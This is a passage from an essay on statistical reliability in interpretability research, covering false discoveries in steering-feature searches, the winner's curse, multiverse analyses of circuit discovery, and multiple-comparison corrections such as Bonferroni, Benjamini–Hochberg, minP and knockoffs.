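*When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research*, a 2017 review, considers 100 true hypotheses and 100 false ones, tested with an α of 0.05 and a power of 0.6. Scientists would get 60 true positives and 5 false ones, so about 8% of their findings would be false. With 10 true hypotheses and 190 false ones, they would get 6 true positives and 9.5 false ones, so most of their findings would be false. Low power also raises the share of false findings. If the 50 real hedging features worked on 30% of prompts instead of 50%, only about 11 would succeed, and the share of false successes would rise from 9% to 27%.

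Researchers usually don't know $\pi$. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) provides one of the few estimates. It examined 512 highly active SAE features in Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and selected 129 (about 25%) as related to positive or negative sentiment, using a method designed to keep the false discovery rate at 10%. If a quarter of the 10,000 hedging candidates were real, only about one success in 700 would be false.

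Carrying the 25% over would be rash, though, because it is the share of features the method selected, which includes some false discoveries and leaves out any real features the method missed. It also comes from a single-author preprint on one model and one very broad concept. The selected features are ones whose activity correlates with sentiment, and they may not change the output when someone steers with them.

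In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example of the difference between a feature's association with an answer and its effect on that answer. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Guo, Li and Chen ranked features by how strongly their activity was associated with the answer. Ablating the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 40.3%. A list of associated features may therefore include many that have little effect when a researcher intervenes on them.

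Scientists have argued for two decades about what this kind of calculation implies. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) used it to conclude that for most study designs, a claimed finding is more likely to be false than true. Goodman and Greenland (2007) replied that false claims are indeed more common than many people suspect, but that the proof was partly circular because his model allowed no study to provide more than modest evidence. The 2022 paper *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that critics have also found his assumptions too pessimistic, and that his framework treats every hypothesis as either true or false.

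The hedging example has the same weaknesses. The 10%, the 50 features and the 5 features are all invented, and the example treats each steering effect as either useless or real, though effects come in every size. It illustrates how the risk behaves but doesn't estimate how many published steering results are false. Such an estimate would require some idea of how many candidates are real.

### The winner's curse

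A search also exaggerates the size of the effects it finds. Suppose that 10,000 features have no effect, and that a researcher measures each with independent, normally distributed random error. The largest measurement will on average be about 3.9 standard errors above zero (the standard error is the typical size of the random error). If the researcher measured the same feature on new prompts, the result would fall back to around zero, because the original measurement was high only through random error on the old prompts.

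| Number of candidates | Expected height of the best null result, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 10,000 candidates to a million adds only one standard error, and cutting the list from 10,000 to 100 still leaves a bias of 2.5 standard errors. Narrowing the search to features with promising labels therefore protects a researcher less than she might hope.

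With 20 prompts and a background rate of 10%, one standard error is 6.7 percentage points, so the table predicts that the best useless feature will score about 36%. The exact calculation gives a higher average, 8.5 passes out of 20 (43%), because scores are skewed upwards when the background rate is close to zero. On 20 new prompts, you would expect the same feature to pass 2.

The winner's curse also applies to real features. If 50 features each cause hedging on half of all prompts, and each is tested on 20 prompts, the best will succeed on about 15 on average. A researcher who selected that feature would be right that it causes hedging, but would report a success rate of 75% when the true rate is 50%.

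How large the exaggeration is depends on how much the candidates really differ. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for it. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true effects among $K$ candidates, $e$ the standard deviation of the error that is separate for each candidate, and $\kappa_K$ the number from the table above. If both follow normal distributions, the winner's measured effect exceeds its true effect on average by

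$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_K$$

If the candidates are all equally good, $s$ is zero and the formula gives the full $e\kappa_K$. If their true effects vary three times as much as the errors, the exaggeration for 10,000 candidates shrinks from 3.9 standard errors to 1.2, because the winner then probably ranks first due to its true effect rather than its error. The formula omits error that all the candidates share. An easy set of prompts, for example, inflates every score equally, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins or add to the winner's curse.

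Hu and Tang tested this on prompt optimisation, where the search has the same form as in interpretability. Small Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for a task, four versions at a time, and kept the best version if it beat the current instructions on a small selection set. When this set had 16 questions, the final score on it was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Some of the gap came from reusing the same questions in every round, which the formula doesn't cover.

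The formula should apply to rewrites that the models accepted in the first round, before they had reused any questions. Hu and Tang adjusted the prediction for these rewrites because the models accepted only apparent improvements. With 16 questions, the adjusted formula predicted an average exaggeration of 9.0 points, and they observed 9.1. The agreement was much worse for individual tasks (7.0 predicted against 12.9 observed in one, 5.9 against 1.9 in another), though each of these averages came from only four to six rewrites.

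Four candidates is a tiny search, and steering experiments commonly use 16 to 20 prompts. It is therefore reasonable to expect steering results to be exaggerated too. The amount will depend on how much the features differ, and they may differ more than four rewrites of the same instructions.

### One analysis that could have been another

All the calculations so far require a count of candidates. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains why they may still apply to a researcher who had one hypothesis and ran one analysis.

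They write a statistical test as $T(y;\varphi)$, where $y$ is the data and $\varphi$ stands for the choices in the analysis, such as what to exclude and which comparison to make. If the researcher fixes $\varphi$ in advance, the p-value is valid. If she tries many versions of $\varphi$ and reports the best, she is fishing. But she may also run a single test, $T(y;\varphi(y))$, after making choices that seemed sensible given the data, when different data would have led her to choose differently. A p-value measures how often chance alone would produce such a result, so its calculation has to account for the choices she would have made with other data.

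One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. They compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. Durante and colleagues published a study of fertility and voting in the same journal and year, but they compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. Both studies got significant results. Beall and Tracy said they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believe them. But a difference in red alone, in pink alone, or in only one of the study's two samples would also have fitted the theory.

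Gelman and Loken consider the argument that a scientist should report what she found, and that different data would rightly have led to a different paper. They are somewhat sympathetic, but point out that accepting it means giving up the p-value, because nobody can then say that a result this strong would be rare if there were no real effect.

Steering researchers face similar choices. Bajwa and Poesio scored every direction and coefficient in two ways, one measuring whether steering changed how the model perceived a situation and the other whether it changed the model's behaviour. They found that the two measures can contradict each other, and published both. A researcher who looked at some outputs and then chose the measure that seemed to capture the effect would have run only one analysis, and might have reported the opposite conclusion. Siu's team had a good reason, unrelated to getting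 a better result, to compare probabilities instead of reading answers from the text, but they still made that choice after seeing outputs.

Such choices can matter more than the number of features. In the hedging example, about 4 of 10,000 useless features reach a 40% pass rate. The table shows what happens if the researcher keeps the 40% standard but is flexible about another choice.

| What the researcher does | Useless features that reach 40% |
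|---|---|
| Runs all 20 prompts and keeps every output | 4 |
| Scores the outputs with two unrelated judges and reports the better result | 8 |
| Discards five failed outputs because they look garbled | 113 |
| Stops after 10 prompts if 4 have passed, and otherwise runs all 20 | 129 |
| Counts an output as hedging if either of the two judges passes it | 241 |

In every row, she tested 10,000 features and can truthfully report a pass rate of at least 40%. The stopping rule adds so many false discoveries because 4 passes out of 10 are far more likely to occur by chance than 8 out of 20. The rule about garbled outputs would be harmless if she applied it without knowing which outputs had passed.

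Gelman and Loken say that none of this would be a huge problem if effects and samples were large and measurements were precise. Some steering effects are large. In the example, a useless feature would pass all 20 prompts with probability $10^{-20}$. If the researcher fixed her measure in advance and a feature scored 20 out of 20, searching through even a hundred million features would not explain the result. The risk of a false discovery is greatest for moderate effects on a handful of prompts, and for reports that give no success rate.

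Papers often print examples without explaining how they were chosen. The report about the bridge showed a single steered answer that hedged. In this model, 88% of useless features would produce at least one such answer among their 20 outputs, and 61% would produce at least two. Guo and colleagues are unusually open about their selection. They say they chose their example about Turkish after the main analysis, using a rule that required the result to favour their own method, and that it was the only case that qualified.

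## How much do conclusions depend on the analyst's settings?

Gelman and Loken's argument concerns analyses that a researcher could have run but didn't. When each analysis takes little compute, she can run them all and see how much her choices affect the conclusion. Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis. The researcher lists the defensible options for every choice, runs every combination, and publishes all the results instead of one.

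*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied this method to circuits. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how their high-risk AI systems work, and a circuit could be part of that documentation. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts, studying the same model with the same software, would write compatible accounts of it.

### 15,840 ways to look for one circuit

The model was GPT-2 small and the task was indirect object identification. In a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave an apple to", the correct next word is "Mary". GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 12 MLPs, which process each token separately. Mahale counts 32,491 connections among these 156 components, the input and the output. To find a circuit, the software estimates how much each connection affects the answer and keeps the highest-scoring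 ones.

Mahale varied seven choices and took every option from a published implementation. The options were seven objectives for scoring connections, four metrics for judging the resulting circuit, three thresholds it had to reach, two variants of the prompts, five random samples of prompts, and seven ablation methods, which differ in what they put in place of a removed activation. Five of the ablation methods need corrupted prompts, which came in four kinds, so these two choices have 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations. That makes 7 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 22 = 18,480 specifications. One objective crashed the software every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit reached the threshold, and the other 7,561 produced a result.

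A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about which layers it mainly lay in (early, middle or late) and how many components it used (sparse, moderate or distributed). All nine possible claims appeared.

The flip rate $F$ is the probability that two specifications, picked at random, lead to different claims. If $N$ specifications produce a result and $n_c$ of them give claim $c$, then

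$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The fraction is the share of pairs that agree. For example, if three analysts say "early" and two say "late", the fraction is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4, so the flip rate is 0.6.

For GPT-2, the flip rate was 73.2%, and with nine possible claims it could not have been much above 89%. The most common claim, a distributed circuit in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the specifications, and the next, a sparse circuit in the late layers, came from 28.5%. Mahale proposes that companies should file a claim only if a large majority of specifications support it. The most lenient version of this rule requires 80%, and none of the claims came close. Even a simpler claim about which part of the input mattered, with only two possible answers, differed in 39.5% of pairs.

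Requiring everyone to make the same choice helped less than you might expect.

| Choice that everyone makes the same way | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric for judging the circuit | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Objective for scoring connections | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |

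The metric mattered most, but a regulator who prescribed one would still see analysts disagree in well over half of all pairs.

### The effect of circuit size

Much of this disagreement comes from the size of the circuits. The size depends on how many connections a circuit needs to reach the threshold, so the analyst doesn't choose it directly. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and most were at one of these extremes.

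| Connections in the circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

A circuit with 10 connections and one with 10,000 will almost always lead to different claims, since size is part of the claim. Based on the counts in the table, only about one pair in five has circuits of equal size. Those pairs disagree 27.5% of the time, while pairs of unequal size disagree about 85% of the time. When Mahale also removed size from the claim, leaving only the layers, equal-sized pairs still disagreed 27.1% of the time.

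But the 27.5% disagreement rate includes circuits of 5,000 or more connections, which all led to the same claim. Without them, pairs of equal-sized circuits lead to different claims about 45% of the time.

Mahale also drew random circuits of the same sizes as the discovered ones. Across all sizes, the random circuits had a flip rate of 67.7%, lower than the 73.2% for the discovered circuits. A random set of 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 components, so it always produces the same claim. Nearly half of the specifications had circuits that large, so the overall rates don't show that the software finds circuits less consistently than chance. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the discovered circuits had the lower flip rate, at 27.5% compared with 42.3% for the random ones. The table shows that this advantage comes entirely from circuits of up to 200 connections. From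 500 to 2,000 connections, the random circuits still agree more, for the same reason as before.

The study has other weaknesses. It is a single-author preprint on one small model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on another model, Pythia-160m. The threshold also removed 52.3% of the specifications, unevenly across metrics. Of the 3,960 specifications for each metric, 3,947 produced a result for comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing a circuit, but only 877 did for sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. Comprehensiveness therefore supplied 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%. Mahale fixed the threshold rule in a preregistered plan and reports the imbalance, but the 41.1% still partly reflects which metric passed the threshold most often.

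The software doesn't include every defensible ablation method. Adding the missing ones would lower the flip rate if they mostly led to the most common claim, so their absence doesn't justify Mahale's description of the flip rate as a lower bound.

### Can different circuits be the same mechanism?

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give evidence that two analysts may keep different connections and still describe the same computation. They used a copying task, in which a model reads a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with "D". They made four sets of prompts from tokens ranging from rare to common in the training data, and a fifth set with tokens sampled according to their frequency. They ran the discovery software three times on each set for each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits.

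The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections that the software found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most of the sets shared alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs on the same set of prompts produced different circuits that did the same thing. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two rules using different components, and in six of these models the tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

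They conclude that the software picks one of many interchangeable circuits. If the same were true of Mahale's circuits, the differences between them would reveal little about how the model works.

Mahale tested this by checking which prompts each circuit answered correctly. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts, on average. Some agreement would occur by chance, so Mahale also reports Cohen's kappa,

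$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from the two accuracies alone. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Two circuits that are each right on 72% of prompts, but on unrelated ones, would agree on about 60% of them and have a kappa of 0. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, and Mahale concludes that they are not interchangeable.

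However, many of these circuits may have had no working mechanism to compare. Accuracy rose from 51% for the smallest circuits to 95% for the largest. If a circuit counts as right when it scores the correct name above the other one, as is usual for this task, 51% is barely better than chance. If two circuits' answers are random, their kappa will be near 0 whatever their internal structure. Among circuits with 95% accuracy, kappa depends on whether a few errors fall on the same prompts, so a low value doesn't rule out a shared mechanism.

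The measured overlap between the circuits has a similar problem. Mahale uses the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The median value was 0.04. But a circuit of 10 connections and one of 10,000 can't score above 0.001 even if the larger contains all of the smaller, and about 18% of all pairs combine these two sizes.

The two studies may therefore both be right. Bayat Makou's team changed only the inputs and compared circuits that could do the task, while Mahale changed the settings and included some circuits that apparently couldn't. Bayat Makou's team also found that one setting matters a great deal. When they kept every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, as many researchers do, instead of only the connections the software selected, the measured accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points.

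### Reading the spread

Gelman helped introduce the term "multiverse analysis" in 2016 but has since argued against taking the method too seriously. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman consider it useful for criticising a study, because it shows what else the researcher could plausibly have reported, but they are much more doubtful about using it to work out what is true.

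It can be difficult to decide which specifications to include. Orben and Przybylski ran many specifications on three datasets about teenagers and digital technology, and concluded that any link with well-being is small. Twenge and colleagues disputed some of their choices, ran their own specifications on the same datasets, and found a substantial negative link between social media use and girls' well-being. Running many analyses did not settle the disagreement, because the two teams disagreed about which analyses to include.

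The specifications may also measure different things. Rohrer and colleagues describe a political science study that reported very large variation in its results. When a critic chose one precise quantity to estimate, many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the variation. Mahale's study is open to the same objection. Finding the components that do the most damage when removed is different from finding the components that are enough on their own, so there is no reason to expect both searches to produce the same circuit. This could be why fixing the metric reduced the flip rate more than fixing any other choice.

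Readers also tend to treat the most frequent result as the most likely one, even though specifications are not equally likely to be correct and many are near-copies of each other. Rohrer and colleagues, following earlier work, call this an "illusion of probability". The stricter alternative is to treat every result that appears, even once, as possible. This requires the researcher to justify every specification, and it often leaves them with nothing definite to say.

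The flip rate is a fairly good measure for Mahale's original question, because a regulator should know if two companies would unknowingly answer different questions and file contradictory accounts. The 80% rule is harder to defend because it treats a count of specifications as evidence for a claim. A company could pass by adding near-copies of the settings that support its preferred answer.

### Changing the prompts

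The sample of prompts made almost no difference to Mahale's claims, but those claims were very coarse. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found much larger effects on individual connections. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on identifying indirect objects, greater-than comparisons, and subject-verb agreement. For each, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and searched for the circuit again in each dataset. This method, called a bootstrap, shows how much a result depends on the particular sample.

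The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits from different resamples.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Greater-than | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The overall average was 0.561, which means that two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one of the eight cases reaches it. That result is less impressive than it looks because, with those settings, the circuit for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small had only one connection.

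To find the cause, they measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The effect of a typical connection varied between prompts by about half its average size, so some of the instability comes from the model itself. Exact measurement needs two runs of the model per connection per prompt, so researchers normally use a faster approximation. With the approximation, the variation between prompts was often larger than the average effect. When researchers then choose a fixed set of connections, small differences in the scores lead to different circuits.

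Circuits were more stable when the team generated fresh prompts (0.790) or paraphrased the old ones (0.799, without the agreement task). The team takes this as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual connections. But I would expect fresh prompts to change the circuit at least as much as resampling the old ones. The circuits also differed greatly in quality. On the indirect-object task, the outputs of the Llama-3.2-1B circuits differed from the full model's on 66% of prompts after resampling but on only 15% with fresh prompts. The two conditions may therefore have differed in more than how the team chose the prompts.

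The team also kept the data fixed and tried seven combinations of settings (approximation, averaging method and ablation method) on the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The resulting circuits had between 10 and 33 connections. Compared with the most typical of the seven, the others had Jaccard indices between 0.086 and 0.571. Yet six of the seven disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts, so a researcher couldn't have used this score to choose between those six.

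Méloux and colleagues note that unstable results could have either of two causes. Several circuits may explain the behaviour equally well, in which case no amount of data would single one out. Or there may be one best circuit hidden by noise, in which case more prompts and better approximations would help.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

In a small enough network, researchers can check every circuit, so noise doesn't affect the answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A".

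They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, 536 interpretations fitted each circuit, for a total of 45,543. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

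The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

Some of these explanations disagree about the algorithm, while others only place the same algorithm in slightly different neurons. The networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, though they think anyone who believes this should show why. As a partial check, they trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They also point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation.

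### Choosing the test model

Researchers who evaluate interpretability methods also have to choose a model to test them on. *The Model Organism Lottery* planted three behaviours, including a preference for Italian food, in models of about 1 billion parameters. It used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. It then tested several tools for detecting the behaviours, including steering and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

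The oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in these models, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned the same behaviours by imitating another model's outputs. Changing the order of the training data made little difference in the one family of models where the team tested it, so the gap isn't just random variation between training runs. A method that looks reliable on one test model may do much worse on another with the same behaviour.

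For the Italian-food models, whether the training method seems to matter depends on which activations the oracles see. The oracles did about equally well across training methods when they saw only the model's own activations, but their success varied greatly when they saw the difference between those activations and the original model's. For steering, the team tested three layers and reported the best score for each model, which slightly inflates every model's score through the winner's curse.

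The team also tested an earlier finding that mixing unrelated text into the training data makes a behaviour harder to detect. In eight comparisons using the oracles, detection became substantially worse in two, substantially better in two, and stayed about the same in four. A researcher who ran only one of these comparisons could have reported any of the three results.

### Instability and false discoveries

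All these studies measure instability, or how much a result changes when the researcher changes something that shouldn't matter. None of them can measure the false discovery rate for a real language model, because that rate depends on which claims about the model are true, and nobody knows which ones are.

A result can be stable and still be wrong. If every analyst had compared the BERT sentiment probe only with random guessing, they would all have wrongly credited BERT's training for the probe's accuracy, and the flip rate would have been zero. Analysts can also reach different results that are all true, as when two researchers find different redundant pathways and each claims only that their pathway is sufficient.

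You can get from one measure to the other with a strong assumption, such as that exactly one of Mahale's nine claims is true. In that case, at most 41.1% of the specifications gave the right answer, and at least 58.9% gave a wrong one. The assumption is doubtful, because a sparse circuit in the late layers and a distributed one in the early layers might both do the task. The percentages also weight every specification equally, whereas real analysts mostly use a few popular settings, so the 73.2% is not the probability that two of them would disagree.

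The flip rate is more useful as a measure of how much freedom an analyst has to search for a preferred result. Of Mahale's 7,561 results, 3,620 placed the circuit mainly in the early layers, 3,299 in the late layers and 642 in the middle layers. A researcher who expected any one of these answers could have found hundreds of defensible specifications to support it.

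## Can statistical correction cope with thousands of candidates?

A researcher who knows how many candidates she tried can require stronger evidence for each one. Several statistical procedures do this, and they differ in which error they limit and how they handle similar candidates. The search for a hedging feature illustrates their drawbacks. As before, she steers with each of 10,000 features on the same 20 prompts, and the judge passes 10% of the outputs from a useless feature and 50% from a real one.

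### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive. The researcher chooses a limit α, usually 5%, divides it by the number of tests $m$, and counts a feature as a success only if its p-value is at most $\alpha/m$. The probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, so if each of the $m$ tests has at most an $\alpha/m$ chance of a false positive, the chance of any false positive is at most α. This holds however strongly the tests depend on each other.

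With 10,000 features, the p-value must be at most 0.000005. A useless feature gets at least 10 passes out of 20 with probability 0.0000072, which is slightly too high. It gets at least 11 with probability 0.0000007, so the required number of passes rises from 8 to 11. The expected number of useless features that succeed falls from about 4 to 0.007, but a real feature now succeeds 41% of the time instead of 87%. If 50 features are real, she finds about 21 of them instead of 43.

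Holm's procedure refines Bonferroni's correction and gives the same guarantee. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. The threshold loosens slightly with each success, but this makes no difference in this search, because features with 10 passes would qualify only after about 3,000 others had. Mandl and colleagues add that Holm's procedure applies the same threshold to the smallest p-value as Bonferroni does, so it can't help a researcher who wants to report only her best result.

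Using more prompts helps much more. If she runs each feature on 40 prompts, the Bonferroni bar is 15 passes, and a real feature reaches it 96% of the time. That bar is a pass rate of 37.5%, slightly lower than the 40% she needed without correction on 20 prompts. So she can correct for 10,000 tests and still find nearly every real feature, though she has to run the model twice as many times.

However, the correction is only as accurate as the p-values, which are calculated by assuming that the judge passes 10% of outputs from useless features. If the true rate is 20%, about 6 useless features will reach 11 passes out of 20, even with the strictest standard correction. The researcher would do better to measure this rate than to guess it, for example by steering with random directions on the same prompts and giving the outputs to the same judge.

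### Benjamini–Hochberg

To limit the share of false positives among the successes (the false discovery rate) instead, researchers usually use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

1. Choose the acceptable false discovery rate $q$, such as 10%.
2. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le kq/m$.
4. Declare the $k$ features with the smallest p-values successes.

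Suppose the researcher sets the threshold at $p_{(k)}$, the $k$-th smallest p-value. If nearly all $m$ candidates are useless, about $m\,p_{(k)}$ of them will have p-values at or below the threshold by chance. Dividing by $k$, the total number of features at or below the threshold, estimates the share that are false positives. The procedure uses the largest threshold for which this estimate is at most $q$.

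In the hedging search, a bar of 8 passes lets through about 4.2 useless features, so she needs at least 42 successes at that bar to keep the estimated false share below 10%. If 50 features are real, she will see about 48 successes and can use the bar of 8. If only 5 are real, she will see eight or nine, which is too few, so the bar usually rises to 10, where she expects only 0.07 useless features. She doesn't need to know in advance how many are real, because the number of successes determines the bar.

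| Real features among 10,000 | Real ones found, Bonferroni at 5% (bar 11) | Typical bar, Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | Real ones found | Useless ones found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 10 | 2.9 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 20.6 | 8 | 43.4 | 4.1 |
| 500 | 206 | 7 | 471 | 23 |

The procedure recovers nearly all the power lost with Bonferroni when many features have real effects, but it is almost as strict as Bonferroni when few do.

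The guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence, probably including the kind between near-copies of the same feature. A stricter version, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, covers any dependence, but for 10,000 tests it divides $q$ by about 9.8. With 50 real features, this would raise the threshold from 8 to 10 and cut the number she finds from 43 to 29.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many searches, so a single search may do much worse when false positives come in groups of near-copies.

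### Shuffling the outcomes and repeating the search

Bonferroni is wasteful when many of the analyses are variations on each other. It charges for 48 tests even if they are so similar that they amount to 25. Mandl and colleagues recommend a procedure called minP, which measures the overlap instead of assuming the worst:

1. Run all the analyses and note the smallest p-value.
2. Shuffle the outcomes at random, which breaks any link between them and whatever is under study.
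3. Run all the analyses on the shuffled data and note the smallest p-value again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000.
5. Report the share of shuffles whose smallest p-value was at or below the original one.

That share is the adjusted p-value. Two analyses that always agree on the real data will also agree on every shuffle, so adding the second doesn't raise the chance of a lucky result or make the correction stricter.

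Mandl and colleagues give the example of a study that reported that women who ate breakfast cereal before pregnancy were more likely to have boys, with a p-value of 0.0034. The study had also looked at many other foods. Critics repeatedly shuffled the babies' sexes and reran the analysis for every food. The smallest p-value was 0.0034 or lower in about 28% of the shuffles, so the adjusted p-value was 0.28.

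In their own blood-oxygen datasets with no real relationship, minP cut the false-positive rate from 70% or more to about 5% at every sample size they tried. Bonferroni kept the rate even lower but detected fewer relationships in the real data.

In general, minP guarantees its error rate only when none of the relationships under test is real. Mandl and colleagues consider this enough for their purpose because all 48 analyses address the same question. If high blood oxygen really does affect complications, it matters little that the researcher reports the version based on medians when only the version based on means is true. But tests of 10,000 features address 10,000 different questions, and a false report about feature 7,000 is still an error even if feature 12 really does cause hedging. Researchers can therefore use minP most confidently when they test a single feature or vector with many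 coefficients, metrics and prompt formats.

It can also be hard to decide what to shuffle. If she is looking for features whose activity correlates with sentiment, she can shuffle the sentiment labels and reuse her existing activations, which takes little compute. With a difference-in-means vector, she has to build a new vector from the shuffled labels and run the model again for every setting. For a grid of sixty settings, like the one Siu and colleagues searched, 1,000 shuffles would require 60,000 more tests. Luo and colleagues also found that vectors from shuffled labels can be nearly parallel to the original, in which case minP would be too strict. An SAE feature isn't built from labels, so she has none to shuffle. She could use random directions instead, but each repetition would mean searching another 10,000 candidates.

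### Knockoffs

Another way to limit the false discovery rate is to give every real feature a fake partner and see which of the two looks more useful. The fake, called a knockoff, should have the same correlations with the other features as the original, but it should contain no information about the outcome beyond what the real features already provide. Enkhbayar used this method to select the 129 sentiment features in Pythia-70M mentioned earlier, starting from 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative:

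1. Measure how active each of the SAE's 32,768 features is on the sentences, and keep the 512 with the highest average activity.
2. Create a knockoff of each of the 512 features.
3. Train one classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero.
4. Score each feature as $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, where $\beta_j$ is the weight on the original and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight on its knockoff.
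5. Find the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

6. Select every feature with $W_j \ge t$.

If a feature adds no information about sentiment, its knockoff is just as useful to the classifier, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many useless features got strongly positive ones. With a target of 10%, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 features reached it, so the formula allows at most 11 features with scores of −0.158 or lower.

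The 10% guarantee requires that swapping a feature with its knockoff not change the joint distribution of all the columns. Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution with the same averages and covariances as the real features. But SAE features are never negative and are usually zero on most text, whereas a normally distributed variable is almost never exactly zero. The feature with the third-highest score was active on only 5% of sentences, so its knockoff is easy to tell apart from it. Enkhbayar mentions the normal approximation in the abstract but doesn't test how much it affects the error rate, so 10% is better read as a target than as a proven limit.

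Choosing the 512 most active features did not bias the test, because that step ignored the sentiment labels. But the 25% applies only to those features, which make up less than 2% of the SAE. A rare feature that fires only on scathing reviews would probably not be among them.

Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% "represent noise or spurious correlations". This doesn't follow, because the method can miss real features. The knockoff test checks whether a feature adds information once all the other features are known. If two features both track praise, each makes the other partly redundant, and the method may select only one or neither. Enkhbayar's knockoffs make this worse because a single setting controls how far they all differ from their originals. If even a few features are nearly redundant, that setting has to be small, so the knockoffs become close copies of the originals and the test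 loses much of its power.

The paper also describes features with strongly negative scores as actively misleading. But some useless features get negative scores by chance, and the method uses those scores to estimate the error. A second random set of knockoffs might give the same features positive scores. Enkhbayar used only one random seed, so the study doesn't show how much the list of 129 would change. The study also reports the classifier's accuracy, 77.4%, only on the sentences used to train it.

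### How many prompts does an estimate need?

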